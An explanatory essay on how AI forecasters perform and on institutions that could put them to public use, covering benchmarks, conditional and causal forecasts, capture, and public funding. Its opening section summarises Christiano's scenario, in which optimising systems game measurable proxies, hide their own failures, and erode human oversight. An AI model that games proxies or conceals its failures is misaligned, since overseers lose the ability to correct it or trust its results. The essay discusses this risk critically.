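# Institutional designs for turning AI forecasting toward public deliberation

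## What would it mean for forecasting to serve public deliberation?

An AI forecaster is a language model, usually with search and other tools, that estimates the probability of future events, such as a bill passing or a price rising. These systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters on many kinds of question. Their first heavy users are traders, companies and lobbyists. Public deliberation is a much older practice, in which citizens weigh evidence and reasons together before they judge what should be done. It has always relied on forecasts of some sort, because arguments about a tax or a power station are partly about its effects.

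A forecast cannot settle a policy argument. A resident who knows exactly how a policy will affect electricity bills still has to decide whether the result is fair, and whether bills were the right thing to worry about. Forecasting serves deliberation when the people who have to decide can ask their own questions, check the answers, and judge for themselves what matters. Cheap and accurate forecasts do not ensure this on their own, and arguably they may make it less likely.

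### Christiano's argument

The argument comes from the literature on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. *What failure looks like* (Christiano 2019) begins with a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and see which work, or can build a model that predicts his behaviour and search for the action that will win his vote. Both techniques are powerful when success is easy to measure over a short time. Helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because the answer depends on whether her victory would help create the kind of society he wants, and counting votes doesn't measure that. Trial and error alone is not enough, so the helper has to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well.

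People and organisations already find measurable goals easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, because it lets them try many more strategies and search very large spaces of possible actions. At present, people strongly influence where society goes by thinking and talking about the future they want. He expects that influence to weaken relative to new forms of reasoning sharpened by trial and error.

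People will try to harness the new reasoning by giving it measurable proxies for goals that are hard to measure, such as profit for value to customers or reported crime for actual crime. Under enough pressure, improving the proxy no longer serves the goal. A police force that optimises for few complaints and a strong reported sense of security ends up suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures. For a while, people notice, improve the proxy and forbid the worst abuses. But as the system grows more complex, fixing it also becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people hand that work over to more trial and error, which again aims at something easy to measure. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. And since looking prosperous is one of the measured goals, people may never all agree that things have gone wrong.

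In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021) on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared humanity's position at that stage to that of a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, finds that nothing ever happens, and can't find out whom to hold accountable. He also described a related fear, which he considered separate from alignment. He said that humanity is, or should be, in a long process of working out what it wants and how people should live together. He feared that AI will change how people talk to each other during this process, and that if the process goes badly, there will be nobody outside it to call for another attempt.

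*What failure looks like* describes a world that has failed to solve alignment, but the mechanism it describes matters for public institutions even if alignment is solved. A property developer's forecasting system may do exactly what the developer wants and still leave the residents negotiating with the developer outmatched.

### The objection from slow feedback

The most serious objection is about time. Donald Hobson, commenting beneath Christiano's post, imagined a system tasked with cutting crime figures that discovers it can do so by making reporting forms longer. People would quickly notice and fix the problem. The system would need many such rounds to find a method that nobody noticed, and each scandal would delay the next deployment. Most politically important goals have similarly slow feedback. Ten minutes of data on reported crime is almost no help in working out how to reduce it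 over ten years, and by the time ten years of data exist, the city has changed and regulators, courts and newspapers have adapted.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a post on the same forum, supports the objection with a precedent. In the late 1940s George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient method for solving a large class of planning problems, and he later had a computer use it to choose his diet. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list and got 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate what common sense suggested. The precedent is limited because anybody can see that the menu is absurd, while Christiano worries about cases in which the output looks fine. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives a more general reason for patience. It argues that AI has its impact only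 as people turn new methods into applications and those applications spread through the economy, and that there are speed limits at each stage. Slow diffusion would give institutions more time to respond.

When Tobias Baumann asked why AI should worsen a fault that human organisations have always had, Christiano answered that machine learning consists largely of techniques that "try a bunch of things and do more of what works", so it disproportionately helps with goals that can be pursued this way. He later conceded that his post had glossed over the key point about slow feedback. He argues that slow feedback may not protect anyone, because a system that predicts well over short periods may also predict well over long ones, for example by applying a short-range predictor repeatedly, and developers will look hard for any method that works. He does not deny that AI will improve human reasoning,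 but he argues that this will not stop people's *share* of control from shrinking, because automated reasoners benefit from the same improvements.

How far skill at short horizons transfers to long ones is an empirical question, and neither side of this exchange had the measurements to settle it. Christiano's own median expectation, he wrote under the post, was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. But a smaller claim mostly survives the objection, because politics has many short feedback loops. A click, a donation or a councillor's reply to an email comes back within days, even when the effects of the policy take a decade. Slow feedback therefore protects the outcomes of policy more than it protects the conversation about policy, which is what citizens' deliberation consists of.

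Rohin Shah, another commenter under the post, thought it plausible that people would use increasingly capable AI systems to strengthen their own reasoning, which would solve much of the problem. He may well be right, but somebody has to organise and pay for that work, and a trader or lobbyist has a much clearer reason to pay than a citizen does.

### Optimising actors and deliberating publics

An optimising actor is a firm, campaign or agency that pursues a measurable goal by testing many actions and keeping those that work. A deliberating public is a group of citizens who weigh evidence and reasons together before judging what should be done.

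The same organisation can both optimise and deliberate, so companies don't all belong in one category and community groups in the other. An imaginary charity for people with a rare kidney disease wants the health service to pay for a new drug. Its staff optimise their lobbying by sending legislators two versions of every email, counting the meetings that follow and dropping the weaker version. They also use patient data to predict which legislator will respond to which family's story. But the charity deliberates too, at a members' meeting each spring where patients and carers hear from doctors and argue about whether the drug is worth campaigning for at all, or whether better home nursing would do more for more of them. Some members change their minds, and legislators would be worse informed without these discussions.

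So the terms describe activities, and one body can engage in both within the same week. A restriction on "lobbyists" would cover the charity's spring meeting as well as its email tests, while an exemption for charities would allow the email tests and encourage companies to set up charities. Rules that apply to a particular use of a forecast are more likely to cover what their drafters intend.

### What a forecast is, and how to score one

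A forecast here means a probability for an event that people have defined well enough to agree afterwards whether it happened. An example is a 70% probability that the average household electricity bill in 2030 will be at least 10% higher than today's, after inflation. "Bills will become a problem" is too vague to qualify.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

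Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of questions, pᵢ the forecast probability for question i, and oᵢ its outcome. Lower is better. A 70% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event does not happen, the same forecast scores 0.7² = 0.49. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever the world does, which makes 0.25 a handy mark of knowing nothing.

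Squaring the error gives a forecaster the lowest, and therefore best, expected score when she reports what she believes. If she believes the chance is 70% and reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 90%, it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. In general, the expected penalty for misreporting is the square of the gap between the reported and believed probabilities, here 0.2² = 0.04. This incentive works only on people who care about the score. A consultant whose fee depends on how a council votes may accept a worse one. Judging a forecaster also takes a long list of questions with known answers, because a single question reveals very little when events given a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten.

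### A cap on data-centre connections

Suppose that a region must decide whether to cap new power connections for data centres. A developer wants to build several, which the local utility would have to supply. Residents wonder what will happen to their household bills. Bills could rise if the utility builds new lines and substations and spreads the cost over all its customers, or fall if the data centres cover a good part of the grid's existing fixed costs. The developer also wants to know, because higher bills are the best argument against its project, and so does the utility, because it has to defend its charges before a regulator.

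All three might ask an AI forecaster and get three different kinds of answer. An unconditional forecast gives the probability of an event, such as a steep rise in bills by 2030, all things considered. A conditional forecast gives the probability of that event given that something else happens, such as the region adopting the cap. A causal forecast estimates how much adopting the cap would itself change the probability. People easily mistake a conditional forecast for a causal one, which can reverse their conclusion.

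In an invented example, the grid in 2030 is equally likely to be strained or slack. Councillors are more likely to adopt a cap if they expect strain, and strain also raises bills.

| Grid in 2030 | Chance that the region adopts the cap | Chance of a steep rise with the cap | Chance of a steep rise without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strained | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Slack | 20% | 20% | 30% |

The causal forecast is that the cap lowers the chance of a steep rise in bills by 10 percentage points, whether the grid is strained or slack. The conditional forecasts depend on what the region's decision suggests about the grid. If we learn only that the region has adopted the cap, the grid is probably strained, and the chance of a steep rise is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%. If we learn only that the region has rejected it, the grid is probably slack, and the chance is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%. The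 unconditional forecast is 50%. A developer could print the 60% and the 40% side by side on a leaflet and leave residents with the impression that a cap raises bills, even though both figures are correct.

Residents need the causal forecast, but nobody can score it directly. If the region adopts the cap, analysts in 2030 can check the 60% forecast against the bills, but they cannot check the 40% forecast because nobody will observe what people would have paid without a cap. An excellent Brier score on other questions is some evidence of good judgement, but it does not establish that the causal estimate is accurate. The developer can test its letters more easily. It can send two versions to randomly chosen households and learn from the replies within a couple of weeks which one causes more people to oppose the cap. It can repeat the test as often as it likes, whereas the region decides about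 the cap once. Christiano distinguishes between winning Bob's vote and helping Bob decide, and in this case the first is easier to test.

### Four designs, and where capture enters

Four institutional designs might shift the balance toward the residents. Government could provide or pay for an AI forecaster as a public option alongside private ones, so that residents can ask about bills without hiring a consultant. The law could require forecast disclosure, meaning that the developer and the utility must publish any forecast they use to influence the decision, along with its model, data, assumptions and sponsor. The region could bring forecasts into a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lottery to reflect the population, which deliberates before making recommendations. Or the law could limit targeting models, which predict how particular people will respond so that a campaign can choose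 a message, price or approach for each. Few governments have tried any of this with AI forecasters, so most of the evidence is by analogy from weather services, fiscal councils (independent bodies that forecast the economy and budget or check the government's own forecasts), disclosure law and assemblies that worked without AI.

Each of these institutions is vulnerable to capture, in which an institution meant to serve the public comes to serve a narrower interest. Capture can occur at five points in a forecasting institution, and the region's decision offers an example of each.

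Capture can begin with the choice of question. "Will the average bill rise by 10% by 2030?" omits the effect on the poorest households and any costs that arrive in 2035. Officials may choose it without bad intent because the utility already publishes the average, which is usually how proxies come into use. Capture can also occur through the data, since the utility knows which connection requests are firm and which are speculative, and can release the figures that suit its case. It can affect the model if the vendor that builds the public forecaster earns most of its income from data-centre developers, or if staff run six versions and keep the most agreeable. A ministry that dislikes a forecast can withhold it until after the vote. Capture can also affect how the result is used, as when a council presents a conditional forecast as causal, or quotes a probability about bills to close a discussion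 that was about fairness.

Accuracy is only a partial safeguard against all this. Given enough questions and years, skewed data or a skewed model will tend to show up in the Brier score. But the score doesn't account for questions that nobody asked or for a forecast that came out a week late. A forecaster with a superb record can still work entirely to the developer's advantage if the developer decides what it forecasts and who sees the results.

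## How good are AI forecasters, and who gains from them first?

The evidence that AI forecasters match the best human ones comes from questions whose answers are clear and mostly arrive within a few months. Policy questions often lack such clear or quick answers, and nobody has shown that the systems do equally well on those. Traders and companies can already make money from the questions the systems answer well, which gives them a head start over citizens.

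### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models inside a program that takes them through research step by step. Scott Alexander described using one in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He wanted to know whether a project started by philanthropists to end respiratory infections such as the common cold would work. To make the question precise, he asked a system from the startup FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had read 16 websites and launched three subagents, copies of the model that each do part of the research. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7%, with reasons and 212 sources, at a cost of $8.

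The reasons were sensible. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and the project would need trials, approval and mass use by 2040. The United States also does not routinely count colds, so even a real success might be hard to demonstrate. A rival system from Preseen, another startup, gave 8.8%. A superforecaster, someone with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave 5–10% depending on how she read the wording. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three forecasts may share a mistake, and nobody can score them until 2040.

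The British startup Cassi uses a similar process, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Its program writes sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent material, and removes anything outdated or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

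Much of the research involves finding base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. For the region's decision about data centres, an agent might look up every utility that took on comparable new demand and count how many raised household bills steeply within five years. The forecaster behind the newsletter Telling the Future, who works with Preseen, thinks this thoroughness is the agents' main advantage. People often use judgement because a full analysis would take too long, but an agent can do a week of human research in half an hour. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another. However, agents can't open some web pages, sometimes misapply probability, and can be too confident in their own reasoning.

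Combining several forecasts helps because their errors partly cancel. If each of n forecasts has error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging the forecasts of ten agents reduces the error variance by only 18% if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, as might happen with copies of one model reading the same news. With a correlation of 0.2, the reduction is 72%. This is a good reason to mix models from different companies, as the best systems do, according to the Hindustan Times.

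Developers can also test a system on a past event using only data from before it happened, then change the system's instructions and run it again. Human forecasters can't repeat a test this way because they remember the outcome. The method works only if the model did not learn the outcome in training, which is hard to guarantee, so forecasts of events that have not yet happened are better evidence of skill.

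### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasters with superforecasters on such events. Each round contains 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from templates and data such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where people bet on events or estimate their chances.

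*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) reported that language models did significantly worse than the superforecasters' median forecast. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer detect a difference between superforecasters and the best systems. Cassi's system was the strongest. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were between 14% and 16%, so a modest human lead over those remains quite possible. Cassi's system also scored above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before, but the institute said the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

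Good Judgment replied eight days later in *Not So Fast*. It sells superforecasters' work, so it has a stake in the outcome, but its complaint about the human baseline is fair. The superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating. They usually discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news comes in, and research shows that teams forecast better. The AI systems have improved since 2024 and face newer questions. ForecastBench adjusts for the difficulty of each question set, much as scoring against par allows golfers to be compared across courses.

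Good Judgment also objects that dataset questions suit machines because they reward looking up a long data series and calculating a base rate. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, published in April, the company added that developers now know the question templates and sources and can train for them. Some market questions are similar, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which climate data will settle. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which should help with the frozen baseline, though Good Judgment doubts that it will fix the design.

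These objections matter a great deal to a client who can choose between an AI forecaster and a well-run human team, but less to the residents, who would not have hired such a team anyway. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, so the residents' realistic alternative to an AI forecaster is a consultant's report that someone else commissioned.

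### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which people and machines answer the same questions at the same time, so its comparisons do not depend on a human baseline from 2024. The Hindustan Times reported that AIs took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in the summer 2026 round of its best-known tournament, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which ended in September. Entrants forecast, for example, whether an American state or EU country would restrict data-centre development.

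A Cup is a noisy test because it has only about fifty questions, and its entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world. When Astral Codex Ten compared the spring results with the standings partway through the summer, only two of the humans in the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and Preseen's bot had dropped from third to fortieth.

FutureEval, another Metaculus project, recruits professional forecasters with strong records and compares their team with a team of bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

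| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In July, Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large leads in these contests as support for its case. The 2026 scores remove most of that support. The best human forecasters may still have some advantage, since four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the summer. The summer figure is for a team of the ten best bots, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08, so a citizen who picks an AI forecaster at random should not expect it to perform as well as the winners.

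### How much comes from the market price

For each market question, ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. A price of 36 cents on a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens is roughly a 36% forecast, and repeating it is a decent strategy. The forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly. The superforecasters also saw prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations.

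Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what an entrant would score by copying every price. ForecastBench reports results on a scale from the Brier score B, after adjusting B for difficulty:

index = (1 − √B) × 100

Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. Copying the prices gives 70.93, and in August 2026, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than that. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, so both seem to have improved on the prices.

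Dominus also ran a stricter test on 527 entrants. He found that 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better, once he allowed for the lucky results that 527 tests will produce. The test is harder than he suggests. He says the entrants lost to the price they saw, but the benchmark's adjustment uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer and more accurate. Cassi's system and the superforecasters both pass if only those two are tested, and there is a case for doing that because other people had singled them out beforehand. Still, most AI forecasters do no better than if they had repeated the market price they saw.

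For public use, another of his results is more worrying. ForecastBench runs its own simple models on identical questions with and without the price. With it, they score 68.1. Without it, they score 51.5, hardly better than answering 50% every time. These models lack the search tools and elaborate programs of the leading systems, which should do better. But a region's household bills in 2030 are unlikely to have a prediction market at all, and good scores on questions that do have one may overstate how well a system would do. (Where a market exists, a forecaster that copies it will also copy the effects of any manipulation.)

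The Financial Times ran a related test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onward. By Good Judgment's account, the AI forecaster did only as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, Good Judgment's superforecasters were certain of a rate cut, which did happen, while the market put the probability in the low 90s and the AI forecaster at times put it below 90%. The test covers a small number of meetings on one subject, and the summary comes from a company that sells human forecasts, but it suggests that an AI forecaster can match a market without being capable of identifying where the market is wrong.

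### Conditional, causal and long-range forecasts

Residents deciding about a cap on connections want to know what the cap would do over many years, and these tournaments hardly test that.

Even conditional forecasts seem to be harder for AI forecasters than ordinary ones. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this around late 2025 and found that the systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions. They seemed not to fully understand the concept. Alexander reported the result on Astral Codex Ten in November 2026, after talking to the institute's researchers, but didn't give scores or the number of questions. The researchers thought AI forecasters were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions but expected gradual improvement, and they were preparing a new experiment. Cassi disagreed, telling Alexander that it was confident in its conditional forecasts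 and already sold them to institutions (Astral Codex Ten, *Open Thread 461*). Those sales are some evidence that the forecasts are useful, but a scored test would be much better evidence.

Causal forecasts are harder still. In July, Alexander hoped one could simply ask an AI forecaster for the causal answer. The institute's researchers were not keen on this and suggested building the answer from many conditional forecasts.

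In the invented example of the data-centre cap, the plain conditional forecasts made the cap look harmful because councillors were more likely to adopt it when they expected a strained grid. The remedy is to forecast each combination of cap and grid separately, and then to give the two equally likely states of the grid the same weights whether or not the region adopts the cap:

With the cap: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%

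Without the cap: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%

The cap now lowers the chance of a steep rise by 10 percentage points, which is the right answer. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out something that affects both the decision and the bills. It can also fail if the forecaster holds fixed something the cap changes, such as the number of substations the utility builds, because this removes part of the effect residents are asking about. So the forecaster has to judge what causes what before doing the calculation.

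FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide for its customers, directs people who control the condition to a separate tool that forecasts the outcome of each choice. Alexander found no studies of how well such methods work. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to measure this in Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change a single decision and play from there many times to measure the decision's causal effect directly. An AI forecaster that confuses conditional and causal questions in Freeciv will probably confuse them elsewhere. Success in Freeciv would be weaker evidence of how a forecaster would do elsewhere, because the game's rules are much simpler than, for example, a regional electricity market.

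Hardly any long-range AI forecasts can be scored yet. ForecastBench includes questions that look up to ten years ahead, but Good Judgment pointed out that few of the benchmark's questions had resolved by April 2026, and most of those had the shortest horizons. The Metaculus Cup covers four months. A forecaster at Mantic, another startup, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks people still have an advantage over periods of years, although competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this properly. Part of Christiano's argument depends on whether skill at short horizons transfers to long ones, which is still unknown.

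People are publishing long-range AI forecasts anyway. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI forecasters put the chance that AI will kill a tenth of the world's population at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The project also forecasts smaller disasters, such as one that kills a thousand people. People will be able to check these forecasts sooner, and they may provide some evidence about the larger risks.

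The data-centre decision is harder still because demand for electricity depends partly on how fast AI advances. Astral Codex Ten reports that both human and AI superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated that pace. Some of the institute's researchers think these underestimates were one large correlated error that may not recur. Others suspect that base rates work badly in this field. If the second group is right, the residents' forecast could be wrong even if the forecaster has an excellent record on elections and oil prices.

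### The early buyers

Preseen's cofounder Veniamin Veselovsky told Hürriyet Daily News that hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers because they can move fast when they expect to make money. Mantic said that some of its customers already use its forecasts for trading. It also provides a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in the company's sector, and it has worked for the British government. So public bodies can be early buyers too, but citizens can't use the forecasts that officials buy unless the officials publish them.

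Lobbyists were paying for political predictions before language models could make them. FiscalNote, a company in Washington, collects bills, voting records and regulations, and predicts how individual legislators will vote. In MIT Technology Review's *Tim Hwang’s FiscalNote is revolutionizing Washington lobbying with big data* (2018), the public-relations consultant Sue Zoldak said she uses the predictions to decide whether to direct a client's message at particular districts. FiscalNote then had 1,300 clients, who paid between $10,000 and several hundred thousand dollars a year, and rivals such as Quorum also sold to lobbyists. In June 2025 FiscalNote said it had nearly 4,000 customers and announced a feature that predicts whether a bill will reach the floor and pass in each chamber, but the announcement gave no accuracy figures.

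A good forecast of each legislator's vote would help a lobbyist choose whom to meet. If ten members of a 100-member legislature are undecided about a bill and she has time for ten meetings, she will meet one undecided member on average by picking at random. With the forecast, she can meet all ten.

FiscalNote's founder, Tim Hwang, says the company's political prediction service levels the playing field because a local union can now get the same information about lawmakers as a huge corporation. Its customers have included an animal-welfare society as well as Toyota. Lorelei Kelly, who studied Congress at Georgetown University, replied that even small groups paid several thousand dollars and that taking part in democracy should be free. The political scientist Tim LaPira expected the service to help the powerful most, because much of lobbying consists of stopping changes to existing law. The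 2018 service was not an AI forecaster in the present sense, so this is evidence only by analogy. It suggests that some community groups do buy political predictions, but that the makers design and price them for professional lobbyists.

### Do optimising actors gain more?

One argument that private interests gain first is that they get quick feedback on their forecasts, as traders do. FutureSearch's portfolio on Kalshi, a prediction market, grew by 6% from an initial $100,000 between June and early September 2026. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but he told Alexander that he could not repeat this because he had taken most of the easy profits and others with similar systems were now competing for the rest. People who lose money are also less likely to tell reporters about it. Lobbyists get quick feedback on their tactics too, but a company planning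 a data centre waits as long as the residents do to learn whether it will be profitable over twenty years.

Tournament results suggest that private data gives less of an advantage than it first appears. Mantic gives its system unusual paywalled datasets, but Jeffrey Liang, a Texan who spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot, won the summer Cup, beating four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Tournament organisers, however, choose questions that the public can follow. The utility's list of firm connection requests might decide the forecast about bills, even though it would not help anybody win the Metaculus Cup. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), an essay on AI tools for understanding the world, warns that people with privileged information will keep a large advantage, and that cheap automated analysis gives organisations more reason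 to be selective about what they reveal.

The optimising actor's largest advantage is probably that it can act alone. In 2018 Southwest Airlines learned through FiscalNote that Rhode Island's airport authority was about to argue for a tax on fuel at the state's largest airport. Southwest sent representatives, and the airlines defeated the bill. A resident with the same warning would have had to persuade other people to care.

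Suppose a decision would cost each of 100,000 households $40 a year, or $4 million in total, and a well-informed letter from one household has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing it. The forecast behind that letter is worth $40 ÷ 10,000, or less than half a cent, to that household. A developer with $4 million at stake, whose submission has a 1 in 100 chance of changing the decision, would gain $40,000 on average. At $8, the forecast is well worth buying for the developer but not for any single household, even though the households together have just as much at stake.

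Money for computation could still give some people an advantage. Forethought warns that if forecasts keep improving with more spending, people who can afford the best ones could use them to outmanoeuvre or manipulate others, and the rich would get richer. Liang's victory suggests that spending has not mattered much so far. Accuracy may also have a ceiling. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error is due to chance. If so, extra spending will soon stop improving accuracy. Alexander thinks the next two years will settle this.

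A rich user can buy more forecasts as well as better ones. Separating the effect of a cap from ten yes-or-no background conditions involves forecasting 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. At $8 each, these would cost $8,192, though a sensible program would share much of the research between them. A developer could easily afford this for each version of its proposal. Even a small edge in accuracy is worth more to a trader than to residents, because the trader profits by being less wrong than the person on the other side of the bet. Residents aren't competing with anyone, so a forecast slightly worse than a hedge fund's would still meet their needs.

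### Do deliberating publics gain more?

One reason the public could benefit is that prices are falling. FutureSearch charges a few dollars for what might cost more than $10,000 from human superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised forecasters. Metaculus has released a tool called Autocast that lets people forecast almost any question, as its product director demonstrated to Hanania in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*. A six-month lag would ruin a trader but seldom matters to a town debating a power line. Hedge funds may well keep paying high prices, and Veselovsky expects ordinary bettors without expensive tools to lose out on prediction markets, but citizens can choose not to bet.

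But low prices do not ensure use. Forethought expects governments, companies and other organisations to be the main users at first, because the tools take time to use well and may need large computing budgets. On this view, the public would benefit mostly through intermediaries such as newspapers and search engines.

Forecasts are also easy to share. If a hundred thousand households split the cost of an $8 forecast, each pays less than a hundredth of a cent, and the forecast is just as useful to them when others read it. Traders keep their forecasts secret because those lose most of their value once everybody has them. Metaculus plans to post its own AI forecasts on every question in a public 2027 contest, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest*. But the contest will have only about 35 questions, probably none of them about a particular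 region's electricity bills. Somebody has to choose the local questions and pay for the answers, and a careful answer with its causal branches costs considerably more than $8.

Forethought's strongest argument for wide access is about common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. If most people at a public meeting have seen a similar forecast, a developer will find it harder to tell each of them a different story. A 2017 analysis by FiscalNote had a similar effect, although it examined existing public comments rather than making a forecast. The company analysed 22 million comments on a plan to repeal American net neutrality rules and found that bots had written hundreds of thousands of the comments supporting repeal, which let everybody see that some of the apparent public support was fake.

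For forecasts, common knowledge requires people to see the same answer and take it seriously. Residents who each ask their own question may get different answers because of small differences in wording. Even the question about colds could refer to the number of colds or the number of people who catch one. A probability alone may also be of little use to them. Telling the Future points out that people making decisions also need to know why something is likely and what would change it, and expresses the hope that AI forecasters can answer such follow-up questions cheaply.

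It is harder to say whether people will accept an unwelcome answer. Alexander asked FutureSearch and Preseen about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, a cause in which his own movement had invested heavily. They gave 1% and 2.2%. He decided that AI forecasters were probably not reliable on this kind of question, and he remained hopeful. He may have been right, given how little anyone knows about their skill on such questions, but residents could use the same argument to dismiss a forecast they dislike about their electricity bills.

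## Should governments own or pay for AI forecasting?

Governments have a good case for paying for some AI forecasts and a much weaker case for owning the models that make them. The forecasts worth paying for are those that help many people make a decision together, because no single person has enough reason to buy them. Weather services and epidemic forecasters have shown that public money can produce good forecasts that everybody can use. The record on political forecasts is worse. The United States has sponsored them since 1994, mainly for its own officials, and most of the programmes have ended.

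### The public-goods argument

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and its supplier can't easily exclude people who haven't paid. A published forecast meets both conditions. Once a newspaper prints the probability that a cap on data-centre connections would raise bills, a thousand more readers can use the figure at almost no extra cost, and they can repeat it to people who never bought the paper.

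Markets supply too few goods of this kind. If a forecast costs c to make and is worth vᵢ to person i, it is worth making when

v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ > c

but a person acting alone will buy it only if her own vᵢ is greater than c. In the earlier example, an $8 forecast was worth about $400 to the 100,000 households together but less than half a cent to each, so none of them would buy it. The developer would, and has no reason to publish it.

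The case for public money is strongest when a forecast stays useful after everyone has seen it, such as a forecast of the effects of a tax, a power line or a school closure. Public money would add little to forecasts for traders, who already pay for their own and keep them secret.

Government decisions can involve enormous sums. Jason Matheny, who runs the research organisation RAND, notes in FAS's *Collaborative Intelligence* that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were multi-trillion-dollar decisions. He reckons that forecasting strategies one percentage point more accurately would be worth tens of billions. This depends on leaders acting on the better forecast, and RAND has its own interest in forecasting, so the figure is better read as an illustration than an estimate.

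A government does not have to make the forecasts, or even pay for them. Charities fund some, and betting on prediction markets produces prices that anyone can see for free. The case for public money depends on whether these sources leave important questions unanswered.

### Why prediction markets leave a gap

A researcher at FutureSearch argued in 2026 that governments should own or pay for AI forecasting. Prediction markets now handle large sums of money, but their owners profit from questions that people want to bet on, few of which would help anyone make a public decision. Bettors earn money only for being right, so they keep their reasoning to themselves. They also duplicate work, because a hundred of them may read the same report separately. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, questions about policy options attract fewer customers than sport, and because these questions are conditional,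 a market has to refund every bet if the condition isn't met.

The FutureSearch researcher would have AI agents work on a hard question together, as a research team does. One might compile data while another studies the people who will make the decision and a third challenges the draft conclusion. The agents would store findings they had checked for reuse in later forecasts, and link each forecast to its evidence so that a sceptical reader could trace any claim to its source. They would also look for public arguments where a forecast was relevant and post it there. He wants grants to pay for the work and the code to be open. He also wants the results published, partly because people seldom look for evidence against a plan they are committed to, and partly because chatbots draw on public information and would pass the forecasts on.

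He spent a few days building a small version. It turned twelve broad questions about AI strategy into narrower ones, from which he picked 36. An agent broke each of these into ten research questions, and he took five of the 36 through to a forecast. He gave current systems 9 out of 10 for finding important questions, but only 6.5 for making them checkable and 6.5 for forecasting from the evidence. The program's questions often had dates too early to be interesting, or were about tests that AI systems had already mastered. These are one person's impressions of results he selected himself. The trial suggests that agents can do each step with some human help, but nobody has scored the forecasts, so we don't know whether they are accurate enough to rely on.

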